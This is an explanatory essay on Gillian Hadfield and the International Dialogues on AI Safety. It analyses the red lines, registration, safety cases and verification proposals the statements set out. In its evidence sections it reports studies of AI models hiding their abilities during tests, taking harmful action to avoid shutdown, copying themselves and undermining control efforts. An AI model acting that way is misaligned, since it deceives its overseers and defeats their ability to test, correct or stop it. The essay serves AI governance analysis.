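# Gillian Hadfield and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

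## What the dialogues are and what part Hadfield played

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are private meetings where scientists and governance experts, mostly from China or Western countries, discuss extreme risks from artificial intelligence and agree on a joint public statement. There have been five since October 2023. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist now at Johns Hopkins University, signed the first four statements.

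Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the series. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the standard textbook on AI. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, was the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). The four wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare for later cooperation, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the research group Russell founded at Berkeley.

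The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Tsinghua AIR gives the dates as 18 to 20 October 2023. The statement came out on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels wrongly places the first dialogue at Bletchley.

CHAI, the Ditchley Foundation and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, were the partners for that event. FAR.AI organised and facilitated it, according to its notice *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*. FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* recounts that Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop the meeting, went on to found the Safe AI Forum. The forum now runs the series. It started as a project under FAR.AI's legal and financial umbrella and is now an independent non-profit,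 as FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). It usually works with a local partner: the Berggruen Institute in Venice, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory in Shanghai, and Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative in London. The forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. Its funders include the Packard Foundation, a Californian charity, whose *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants for the dialogues: $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

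A meeting lasts two to four days. Participants first discuss technical findings and possible regulation in private until they agree on a text. Then they take it to people who might act on it. In Beijing these were senior Chinese officials and company chief executives. In Venice the scientists presented the statement to policymakers and to Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and in Shanghai they met Chinese officials and technology executives again. The organisers report that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, but this is the organisers' own account, and enthusiasm at a private meeting doesn't commit the officials to anything.

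### Hadfield among the computer scientists

Hadfield came to AI from law and economics. The Vector Institute's biographical page, *Gillian K. Hadfield*, lists her as a former president of the Canadian Law and Economics Association and a former senior policy adviser at OpenAI. Much of her research concerns what she calls normativity, the practice by which a group classifies behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable and gets third parties to enforce the distinction. She applies the idea to both institutions and machines. At Johns Hopkins, she leads a group of computer scientists, cognitive scientists and legal scholars who try to build AI systems that can work within human norms. She also develops proposals for "regulatory markets", in which private regulators compete under government supervision.

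Hadfield's training is relevant to the dialogues because the meetings produce regulatory proposals. Those in the Ditchley statement, for example, include registration of powerful models and independent audits. A computer scientist can judge what a dangerous model might do, but it takes different training to work out who must register it, who may inspect it and what happens to a developer that refuses. Hadfield also had ties to the group, as all four conveners are among her co-authors on *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*.

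| Date | Place | Subject of the statement | Hadfield's post at the time | Did she sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | Coordinated action on frontier AI, with registration and audits | University of Toronto | Yes |
| 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing | Red lines for AI development | University of Toronto | Yes |
| 5–8 September 2024 | Venice | AI safety as a global public good | Johns Hopkins University | Yes |
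| 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Deception by AI systems and human control over them | Johns Hopkins University | Yes |
| 17–19 April 2026 | London | Cyberattacks and biological misuse with the help of AI | Johns Hopkins University | Unconfirmed |

Current signatory lists give Hadfield's Johns Hopkins title under all four statements, including the two she signed while at Toronto. The 2023 release from CHAI gives her original titles, Schwartz Reisman Chair in Technology and Society at the Faculty of Law and director of the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute. She is the only one of the nineteen Ditchley signatories whose entry mentions a law faculty. Readers could confuse her with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who signed the Ditchley and Beijing statements.

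It is unclear whether Hadfield took part in the London dialogue. The fullest public account is a Chinese-language notice that includes the complete statement, Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). It gives the venue as the Royal Society and names the four conveners. The text of Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the same four and mentions "numerous other prominent AI researchers". Neither text mentions Hadfield, but her omission is inconclusive because neither names any other guest from outside Tsinghua's circle.

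Apart from the conveners, only Hadfield, Heide and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, appear on the organisers' lists for all of the first four statements. Heide and Gleave ran the organisations behind the meetings, so Hadfield seems to be the only one of the three who was simply a participant.

Tsinghua AIR reports that more than twenty people came to Ditchley Park, and only some of them signed the statement, so signing was a choice. Hadfield's signature is therefore good evidence that she found the text acceptable as a whole. It is much weaker evidence of her view of any single passage, because a joint statement is a compromise, and a signatory may have argued for a clause, put up with it, or wanted something stronger. No published record found so far shows who drafted what. The organisers say the governance experts in Shanghai, including Hadfield, provided expertise on international cooperation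 and governance frameworks, which is about as close as the public record comes to describing her role.

No account by Hadfield of the meetings has turned up. In November 2026, the home page of her website featured the *Science* article and her work on regulatory markets but had nothing on the dialogues. Her silence may just reflect the conventions of such meetings.

### Unofficial diplomacy and the Pugwash model

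Diplomats call such talks Track II, meaning that private experts discuss a matter between states but cannot bind their governments. Talks between governments are Track I. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also describes a "track 1.5" of unofficial talks that involve some government officials. Siddiqui (2025), who works for the Safe AI Forum, and co-authors place IDAIS under Track II and see it as a complement to official steps such as the Bletchley Declaration, which both the United States and China signed. IDAIS doesn't quite fit the Track II definition, since the Venice signatories include an assistant chief executive of a Singaporean government agency.

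The dialogues are unofficial, but some participants are well connected, particularly on the Chinese side. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts three of the Chinese signatories among the country's key policy entrepreneurs on AI: Yao; Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. These connections are a large part of the case for holding the meetings, but they also mean that the Chinese participants and their counterparts may not be equally free to speak.

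Supporters of the dialogues take the Pugwash conferences as their model. In 1955 Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet and warn of the danger of nuclear weapons, and about thirty met in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Gardels, a co-founder of the institute that hosted the Venice dialogue, credits the conferences that followed with influencing several agreements, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Gardels hopes that scientists with inside knowledge of AI and no stake in selling it can have the same moral authority. The Beijing statement also draws the parallel, citing scientific and governmental coordination during the Cold War.

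Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) make the comparison more carefully in *International AI safety dialogues*, a report that IAPS published on the same day as the Ditchley statement. The report is a guide for people who organise such meetings. It draws on three earlier cases (Pugwash, a 1975 conference on the hazards of genetic engineering and a recent series of workshops on AI ethics), handbooks of Track II practice and the authors' own experience. Guest, Aird and Heide grant that Pugwash contributed to the test ban and the missile treaty. They add that a case from decades ago may no longer hold lessons, that Chinese scientists had little part in it, and that some critics thought Pugwash too friendly to communism while others thought it too hostile. The source of funding also matters for anyone who wants to repeat the exercise, since Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of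 its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism.

Guest and colleagues expect two main benefits. Dialogues could make key decision-makers more concerned about AI safety and help them understand it better. They could also be a step toward treaties or other formal cooperation. A public statement helps with both, because American and Chinese developers might each hold back on safety measures if they believe the other side will not reciprocate, and a statement signed by people from both countries is some evidence against that belief.

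The report also sets out three ways in which a dialogue could do harm:

- Talk of catastrophic risk can persuade people that AI will be very powerful, and leave them keener to build it than to make it safe. The authors say that they and their acquaintances have repeatedly watched this happen.
- Participants can lose influence at home if others see them as consorting with an adversary or conducting foreign policy without permission. In the 1960s the Johnson administration avoided Pugwash for fear of such attacks.
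- Researchers may let slip technical insights that help others to build more capable systems. The authors think this risk easy to overstate, since a researcher who wants to share an idea can already publish it.

To protect reputations, they recommend making clear that all participants represent only themselves, and inviting people from third countries so that the event looks less like a contest between the United States and China. Hadfield fitted the second recommendation because she was at a Canadian university during the first two meetings. They also recommend the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. If IDAIS follows the rule, the lack of a record of who argued for what is deliberate.

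The report is limited evidence that dialogues work. It says its authors have little experience of AI safety dialogues, and the Track II handbooks it draws on deal mainly with violent conflict. Heide was also not a neutral observer: he signed the Ditchley statement, was its press contact, and later ran the forum. But the report shows what at least one of the organisers had in mind, and some later practice matches it. IDAIS publishes a statement after each meeting, and the Ditchley statement named only those who signed, not everyone who came, which is close to a compromise the report suggests. The report favours neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland, but the dialogues have met in England, China and Italy.

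The report's list of topics to discuss is also linked to Hadfield. Its central plan combines licences for the largest training runs, safety tests before release, and government tracking of large computing clusters. The plan rests mainly on two papers, and Hadfield co-wrote one of them, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). It is not known whether anybody used the list at Ditchley Park, but ideas she had helped to develop were circulating among the people arranging the meetings.

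The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, has held a longer-running Track II dialogue with Tsinghua University, on AI and national security, since October 2019, according to Brookings (2025). In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), two American participants, Ryan Hass and David Edelman, looked back on seven years of it. Edelman said that mutual interest had kept the talks going without mutual trust. When asked about sceptics who doubt that people outside government can achieve much, Edelman, who has worked in government, replied that officials have no time for a hundred hours of discussion or for fifty-page studies. Outsiders can test ideas for them, and governments keep "total deniability" about the results. Hass described progress as jagged, with meetings that seem to achieve nothing and then a sudden step forward.

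Both men were assessing their own project, and in that conversation neither named a policy a government had adopted because of it. Their point about deniability applies only partly to IDAIS. A government can ignore an IDAIS statement without consequence, but the people who signed it have taken a public position on how governments should regulate AI, and for Hadfield that position is in her own professional field.

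## Ditchley Park and Beijing, 2023 to 2024: registration and red lines

The nineteen people who signed the Ditchley Park statement in October 2023 wanted governments to know who was building powerful AI and to be able to stop it. Their main proposal was to require anyone who created, sold or used a model above a certain level of capability to register it, including open-source copies and derived models. In the text that CHAI published, the signatories explain that governments lack visibility into emerging risks. Hadfield has also proposed a registry separately from the statement.

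Governments would monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. Developers of frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their day, would undergo independent audits of their information security and the safety of their models. They would also give the authorities their risk assessments, risk-management policies and predictions of how each system would behave in outside tests and after release. The predictions are useful because a regulator can later compare them with what happened, and repeated failures would show that a developer doesn't understand its own product.

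The signatories also asked for red lines, which are agreed rules about what an AI system must never do or be able to do. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross the lines. Russell said in the press release that developers who couldn't show their approach was safe "cannot build or deploy their systems."

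The signatories didn't list any red lines, so at that point the shutdown rule had nothing to apply to. The rule is also hard to apply to open-source models, because anyone can download a published model and run it privately. A registry covers only the copies that people register, and a shutdown order can't be enforced on the rest.

The signatories called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. They also wanted advanced systems to follow "appropriate norms and values" as well as their designers' intentions. This wording is close to Hadfield's research on norms, though there is no evidence that she wrote it.

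The English and Chinese versions differ in strength. In English, AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while the Chinese verb means that it will. In English, developers demonstrate safety "to regulators' satisfaction", but in Chinese they must do so to obtain the regulators' approval, which is closer to a licence. These differences may just be translation errors, but both versions have the same list of signatories, so it's unclear which version a given signatory had in mind.

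### The five red lines

The second dialogue, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced the missing list of red lines. The organisers' notice, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), names Hadfield and Xue Lan as governance experts who worked with the computer scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, had joined the group. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five, and the signatories promised to add more at later meetings.

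The red line on autonomous replication or improvement rules out any system that could copy itself, or make itself more capable, "without explicit human approval and assistance". Creating a new system of similar or greater ability also counts. A system crosses the line if it could do any of this alone, even if it never has. Read literally, the wording requires people both to approve the copying and to help with it, so a system that can finish the whole task after a single order already crosses the line. On a looser reading, the order is sufficient approval, and the system does not cross it.

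The red line on power-seeking is that no AI system should act to increase its power and influence "unduly". The signatories gave no examples, but an AI agent that obtains extra computing capacity for an assigned task probably stays within the rule, while keeping the capacity afterwards or gathering far more than the task needs would probably break it.

The red line on weapons is that no system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. To tell whether a system has crossed it, an inspector has to compare what people can do with the system to what they could do with just textbooks and a search engine. The conventions are also an odd standard, because they bind states, whereas the Ditchley signatories worried about terrorists.

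The cyberattack red line forbids AI systems that can autonomously carry out attacks causing serious financial loss or equivalent harm. It doesn't cover a system that only helps a human attacker, however great the damage. The signatories did want to rule out AI help with weapons.

The deception line forbids the ability to mislead designers or regulators "consistently" about whether a system can cross, or is likely to cross, one of the other four lines. It doesn't ban lying in general. Its purpose is to protect the other four lines, because if a model can deliberately fail a test of its hacking skill, a reassuring result on cyberattacks can't be relied on. The same goes for tests of replication or weapons knowledge.

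The replication, cyberattack and deception red lines forbid an ability, while the power-seeking line forbids an action. A developer can test for an ability before release, at least in principle, but may learn of a forbidden action only after the system has taken it. Rules against abilities are also much stricter, since a system can break them without harming anyone. Combined with the Ditchley shutdown rule, which the Beijing signatories didn't repeat, they would require shutting down even a perfectly well-behaved model because of what it could do.

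The signatories set no numerical thresholds for "unduly", "substantially" or "consistently", and they didn't say who would set them. It is unclear, for example, whether a model that fools its testers in one trial out of ten does so "consistently".

### Registration, market access and the burden of proof

As the first step in the Beijing plan for enforcement, each government would immediately require registration of AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. The Ditchley threshold was based on capability alone. Computing power is a useful addition because developers know roughly how much a training run will use before it begins, but they can't measure a model's capabilities until the model exists.

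National regulators would then adopt requirements aligned across the world. International auditors would determine whether a country's regulations met the global standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result. The auditors in the Ditchley plan would instead examine a developer's models.

This would give a government a reason to regulate even if it didn't take the risks seriously. It would work less well on a country with a large home market. It would have little effect on a developer that uses its best system only internally, because that developer has no market access to lose, yet internal use is where AI is most likely to help build its successor. The signatories also called for multilateral institutions with enforcement mechanisms, but they didn't say who would conduct the audits or deny market access.

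They put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, so a regulator wouldn't need to prove that a model was dangerous. Experiments, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs could all serve as evidence. But some of the most useful experiments would be irresponsible, such as releasing a model on the internet to see whether it can spread. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, warn that responsible researchers may never be able to run fully realistic tests for the most dangerous properties. A developer might therefore be unable to prove that a safe system is safe. Later dialogues addressed what such a proof should contain.

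On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of 01.AI. A Financial Times report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, treated the officials' presence as a sign of tacit official endorsement, which seems too strong because the participants had agreed their text the day before and no serving Chinese government official is listed as a signatory. Support from Chinese industry is easier to document. IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance among the Beijing signatories, but nobody from a leading Western developer.

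### Have AI systems crossed the lines?

The most direct claim that AI has crossed a red line concerns replication. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two AI systems, when told to copy themselves, did so without further human help. It is disputed whether copying on instruction crosses the line.

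Other tests support a more cautious conclusion. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench to test the separate skills that self-replication would require. AISI found that five frontier models posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they had many of the component skills and were improving rapidly. In AISI's results from the third quarter of 2025, several of these skills were still improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they assessed conflict. Their review covers models released up to mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

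AI models are moving closer to the red line on cyberattacks. AISI reports that they performed at apprentice level in 2023 and began to complete expert-level tasks, which typically require ten years of experience, in 2025. However, these were test tasks rather than attacks on well-defended companies, and AISI's scale doesn't measure the financial losses a model could cause.

Whether a model crosses the weapons red line can depend on how "substantially" is interpreted. AISI found that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recreating a virus than the internet alone did, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. That increase sounds substantial, but a developer could argue that its model hadn't crossed the line, because such protocols also have legitimate uses in research and a protocol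 is not a weapon design.

The evidence on deception and power seeking is harder to interpret. Uuk and colleagues judge strategic deception "weakly plausible" on the basis of seven assessments. Two of these concern models that hide their abilities during tests, the behaviour closest to the Beijing red line, and both received the grade "speculative" because of weaknesses in method. The nearest evidence on power seeking is an experiment in which sixteen models faced scenarios such as an imminent shutdown. Models acted to preserve themselves, but the scenarios gave them no way to protect their goals except harmful action, so they may have just been solving the problem the researchers had set.

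### AI that helps to build AI

The ban on autonomous improvement has become harder to interpret since laboratories began to hand research over to their models. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on its own use of AI. The headline figure was that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). AI "leads" when it makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and humans supervised the work.

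In practice, Claude probably isn't improving itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", since Anthropic's staff supervise the work. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement in *Research acceleration* (2026), where people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. But the Beijing line concerns what a system is able to do, not how a laboratory chooses to work, and staff could go on supervising a model long after it was able to improve itself without them.

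It is also unclear what people have to approve. If a researcher approves a goal and an agent then picks the experiments, writes the code and passes parts of the work to other agents, the researcher has explicitly approved very little beyond the goal. A regulator would have to decide whether the rule requires approval of every change, every training run or only the finished model. The signatories didn't address this in 2024.

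Anthropic's safety policy contains a more measurable rule, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met when overall progress in capabilities is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. The company wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

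Cotra relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, which evaluates frontier AI, had extensive access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. But a doubling of speed with people still in charge doesn't mean that AI could carry on without them, so Anthropic could meet its own threshold without Claude crossing the Beijing red line.

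The METR assessment also resembles the independent audits the Ditchley signatories wanted, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The Ditchley plan would have required developers to give regulators comprehensive risk assessments, regardless of what the public could see.

### The charge of vagueness

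All this supports the objection that the red lines are too vague to enforce. Two competent inspectors could test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed one, and a developer with a valuable product would dispute the wording. Futurism, a technology news site, similarly called the later Venice statement "relatively vague" about the exact risks and how they might come about.

The Beijing signatories addressed this by writing that researchers should develop methods to "operationalize" the five red lines, or make them measurable, before there is a meaningful risk of a system crossing them. For this, they wanted investment in automated evaluation and in red teaming, where testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. On this view, the lines are general categories that still need detailed rules.

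That is a reasonable way to begin. Law is full of open terms such as "reasonable care" and "undue influence", and courts work out what they mean case by case. But no court interprets the red lines, and a catastrophe would be a bad way to learn what they mean. This answer also works only if measurement stays ahead of capability, and so far it doesn't seem to have. In October 2026 Uuk and colleagues reported that none of the studies they assessed gave strong reason to expect its results to hold outside the experiment.

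More precise red lines may also be harder to agree on. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who signed the Beijing statement, found "remarkable agreement" there on AI safety and the red lines, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024). A later group tried to define red lines in a wider field, including lethal autonomous weapons and human rights. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) warns that its specific lines had notable support but not full consensus. Open wording may have helped make agreement possible in Beijing.

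### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025 red lines became the subject of a public campaign. Russell's research group CHAI, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society organised the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 200 prominent people and more than 50 organisations signed. The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The Beijing statement had set no such deadline. According to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*, the call did not include a list of red lines.

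At a press briefing that The Verge covered, Russell said developers could comply by not building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work) "until they know how to make it safe". Niki Iliadis of The Future Society said voluntary pledges were not enough and the world would eventually need an independent institution "with teeth".

It is unclear whether Hadfield signed the call. Her name isn't on an archived list of the individual signatories, but that list omits the most prominent names, so her absence doesn't prove that she didn't sign.

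By early December 2026, governments had announced no agreement of the kind the campaign wanted. Support within the United Nations had grown, and in September its human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, 2026, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*). An agreement without the United States would leave out much of frontier AI development, including the work of Anthropic and OpenAI, which are based there.

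At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres's deadline is November 2027, almost a year after the campaign's, and the framework would not have to include any red lines.

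## Venice, Shanghai and London, 2024 to 2026: how red lines would be enforced

The Beijing signatories didn't settle who would act if an AI system crossed a red line. Hadfield raised this problem in comments to The New York Times on 16 September 2024, eight days after the third dialogue ended (the article is reprinted in Portside's *Sunday Science*). If there were a catastrophe in six months, or if models were found to be starting to improve themselves, she asked, "who are you going to call?" She said there was no plan for reining in such systems.

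Enforcing red lines requires someone with the legal power to order a shutdown, which is a matter for each country's own law. It also requires warning other countries quickly, since a model that can copy itself over the internet can spread across borders. The Venice signatories, including Hadfield, proposed institutions for both.

### The Venice system

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) first proposes national authorities that can detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together and ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure, and "tripwires", or warning signs that trigger a response. The authorities would also set up incident reporting and contingency plans. In Hadfield's scenario, a laboratory would call its national authority, which would alert the others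 under a plan they had agreed in advance.

The international body would have no stated power to switch off a model. As in the Beijing plan, its main leverage would be access to markets. This might persuade a reluctant government over several years but would be little use in an emergency. The signatories wanted a stronger international regime in the longer term that could prevent the development of catastrophically dangerous models, but they didn't describe how it would work.

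For developers, the system depends on early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line or may already have crossed it. For example, a model in training that shows no sign of being able to copy itself would need only limited testing. If a later version could complete most of the steps needed to copy itself, it would exceed the threshold, and the laboratory would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

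Outside auditors with access to the laboratory's staff, systems and records would check its claims before release. The signatories wrote that states "should" mandate testing and audits, but only that they "could" require independent experts to approve a safety case before further training or deployment. That approval is the strictest part of the plan because it could stop a model during development.

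They didn't think testing alone was enough, because it gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. If testers run a model 3,000 times without a dangerous failure, they can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand runs. With a million uses a day, that still allows for almost a thousand failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful if the model can recognise a test or if people use it in ways the testers didn't try.

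Andrew Yao, one of the conveners, told the Chinese news outlet Yicai that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). For example, a programmer can sometimes prove that a sorting algorithm works on every possible list, but there is no comparable proof that a large language model will behave safely on every request.

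It is less clear what a safety case would have to prove. In the archived copy of the official statement, a safety case is "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the design is safe. In the version Gardels published, developers should show, in a transparent and explainable way, that the probability of harm is low. The official wording is harder to satisfy. The signatories admitted that the science needed to control advanced AI did not yet exist. A strict regulator might therefore have to block every model above the threshold until it did, which the signatories may have intended but did not state.

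The signatories also wanted monitoring to continue after release, partly because AI systems will interact with one another in ways that are hard to predict. Automated checks would test whether the assumptions behind the safety case still held. A safety case for a customer-service model might depend, for example, on the model being unable to run its own code. If a customer connected it to a tool that allowed this, the check should shut the model down. The signatories also suggested that AI engineers should have a personal duty to protect the public, like the duties of doctors and lawyers.

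### Verification and the idea of a public good

Enforcement depends on verification, meaning methods for checking whether another party's safety claims are true. A government might need to know whether a developer reported its test results honestly, or whether the safeguards described in a safety case are in place. Later, one state might want to check another's declarations of large training runs. The Venice signatories listed independent audits, software that records what developers do, and mechanisms built into AI chips as possible methods.

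Checking compliance is difficult because developers and governments don't want to reveal their secrets. An auditor might get around this by running agreed tests on a developer's own machines and taking away only the results. Dong Ting's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, also argues that scientists should develop independent checks that don't expose trade secrets or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Dong adds that verification can't take all the politics out of technology, because somebody still has to decide where the red lines go and where the test data comes from.

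The signatories proposed a series of global research funds to develop such methods. In Gardels's version, the target is a third of AI research and development spending, but in the archived official text it is only "a significant fraction". The official text is probably the better guide to what Hadfield signed, so it would be risky to attribute the one-third target to her based on the Venice statement.

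The official text is also inconsistent about who should pay. One passage lists governments and philanthropists as the funders who would keep the research independent, while another adds corporations, as does Fortune (2024). Corporate money creates a conflict of interest if the research is meant to check the companies' claims. Pooling it with other money would reduce the conflict but not remove it.

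The signatories called AI safety a "global public good" because the risks are global. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep anyone from using. Countries tend to underinvest in such goods. A state that slows its own developers bears most of the burden while the whole world benefits, so each state is tempted to leave the job to others.

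Money alone wouldn't solve this, because AI safety also depends on the least careful country. If five countries supervise their laboratories well and a sixth does not, a disaster in the sixth could still harm all six. This is a good argument for minimum standards in every country with frontier developers, especially China and the United States.

The signatories therefore asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities. The main weakness of this idea is that safety and capabilities overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also more useful to a company or an army. States would have to decide which research they could share, and the Venice statement contains little guidance on how to do so.

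### Shanghai: evidence of deception

Ten months later, in Shanghai, the signatories made a stronger claim about existing systems. They wrote that some already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts", according to the text on the IDAIS site. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future. Concordia AI is a Beijing-based AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement.

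A "propensity" requires some tendency to act without being told, so a model that disables its monitoring software only when a researcher orders it to has shown an ability but not a propensity. This makes the signatories' claim harder to support, and Uuk and colleagues were more cautious about strategic deception in their later review. But the signatories wrote about "some" systems, so a few sound demonstrations would be enough to show they were right.

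They made three demands. One was that developers give assurance of safety through rigorous evaluations, attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring before and after release. This largely repeats the Venice statement. Another was for verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. This also builds on the earlier statements, but the lines are different. Most of the Beijing lines forbade abilities, whereas Concordia AI describes the new ones as "behavioral" and the organisers write of actions that AI must never take.

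Under a behavioural rule, a developer could keep a model that is able to copy itself, as long as it never does. This is more realistic now that the same skills are useful for ordinary software work, but a breach would be detected only after it happened. The Beijing line on power-seeking already had this weakness, and a behavioural rule extends it to the other dangers.

The third demand was for investment in research on systems that are "safe by design", meaning that developers build safety in from the start instead of adding it to a finished model. Most current safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers, are added later. A system that was safe by design might, for example, have a structure that allows mathematical proofs about its behaviour. This would make a convincing safety case much easier to write, but nobody could promise that the research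 would succeed in time.

Hadfield signed this statement. At the World AI Conference, which opened in Shanghai the day after the dialogue ended, she joined a main-stage panel with Yao, Stuart Russell, the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie and Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

### London: attackers with AI

The London statement of April 2026 is mainly about people who use AI to attack others. Hadfield is not confirmed to have signed it, so it is evidence of the dialogues' direction but not of her views.

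The signatories argued that AI lowers the skill attackers need and increases the damage they can do. In the English text that Tsinghua AIR published, they forecast that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They thought some damage was now likely, but that urgent action could keep it from becoming society-wide.

The forecast runs until about April 2027, so it is too early to judge. It may still be hard to judge then, because the signatories didn't specify which capabilities they meant. The statement's figures are also not very exact. The English version puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

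The main regulatory proposal on cyberattacks was for governments and developers to jointly set capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold would have to be tested before release, and its developer might have to delay its wide release. Trusted defenders would get early access to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. These precautions matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because a developer can't recall them after release.

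The signatories wanted a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone" to establish these rules. When a competitor moves ahead, a company can drop a voluntary commitment more easily than a legal obligation. The kind of law they had in mind is unclear. The Chinese version uses a term closer to "legal contract", which suggests an agreement between a government and developers. A contract binds only those who sign it, so a developer that refused to sign could continue as before unless a statute also covered it.

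On biology, the signatories called for orders of synthetic DNA and similar material to be screened compulsorily, and for developers to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from training data. They also proposed graded oversight modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Authorities would get early access to potentially dangerous systems, so that developers would not make the important judgements alone.

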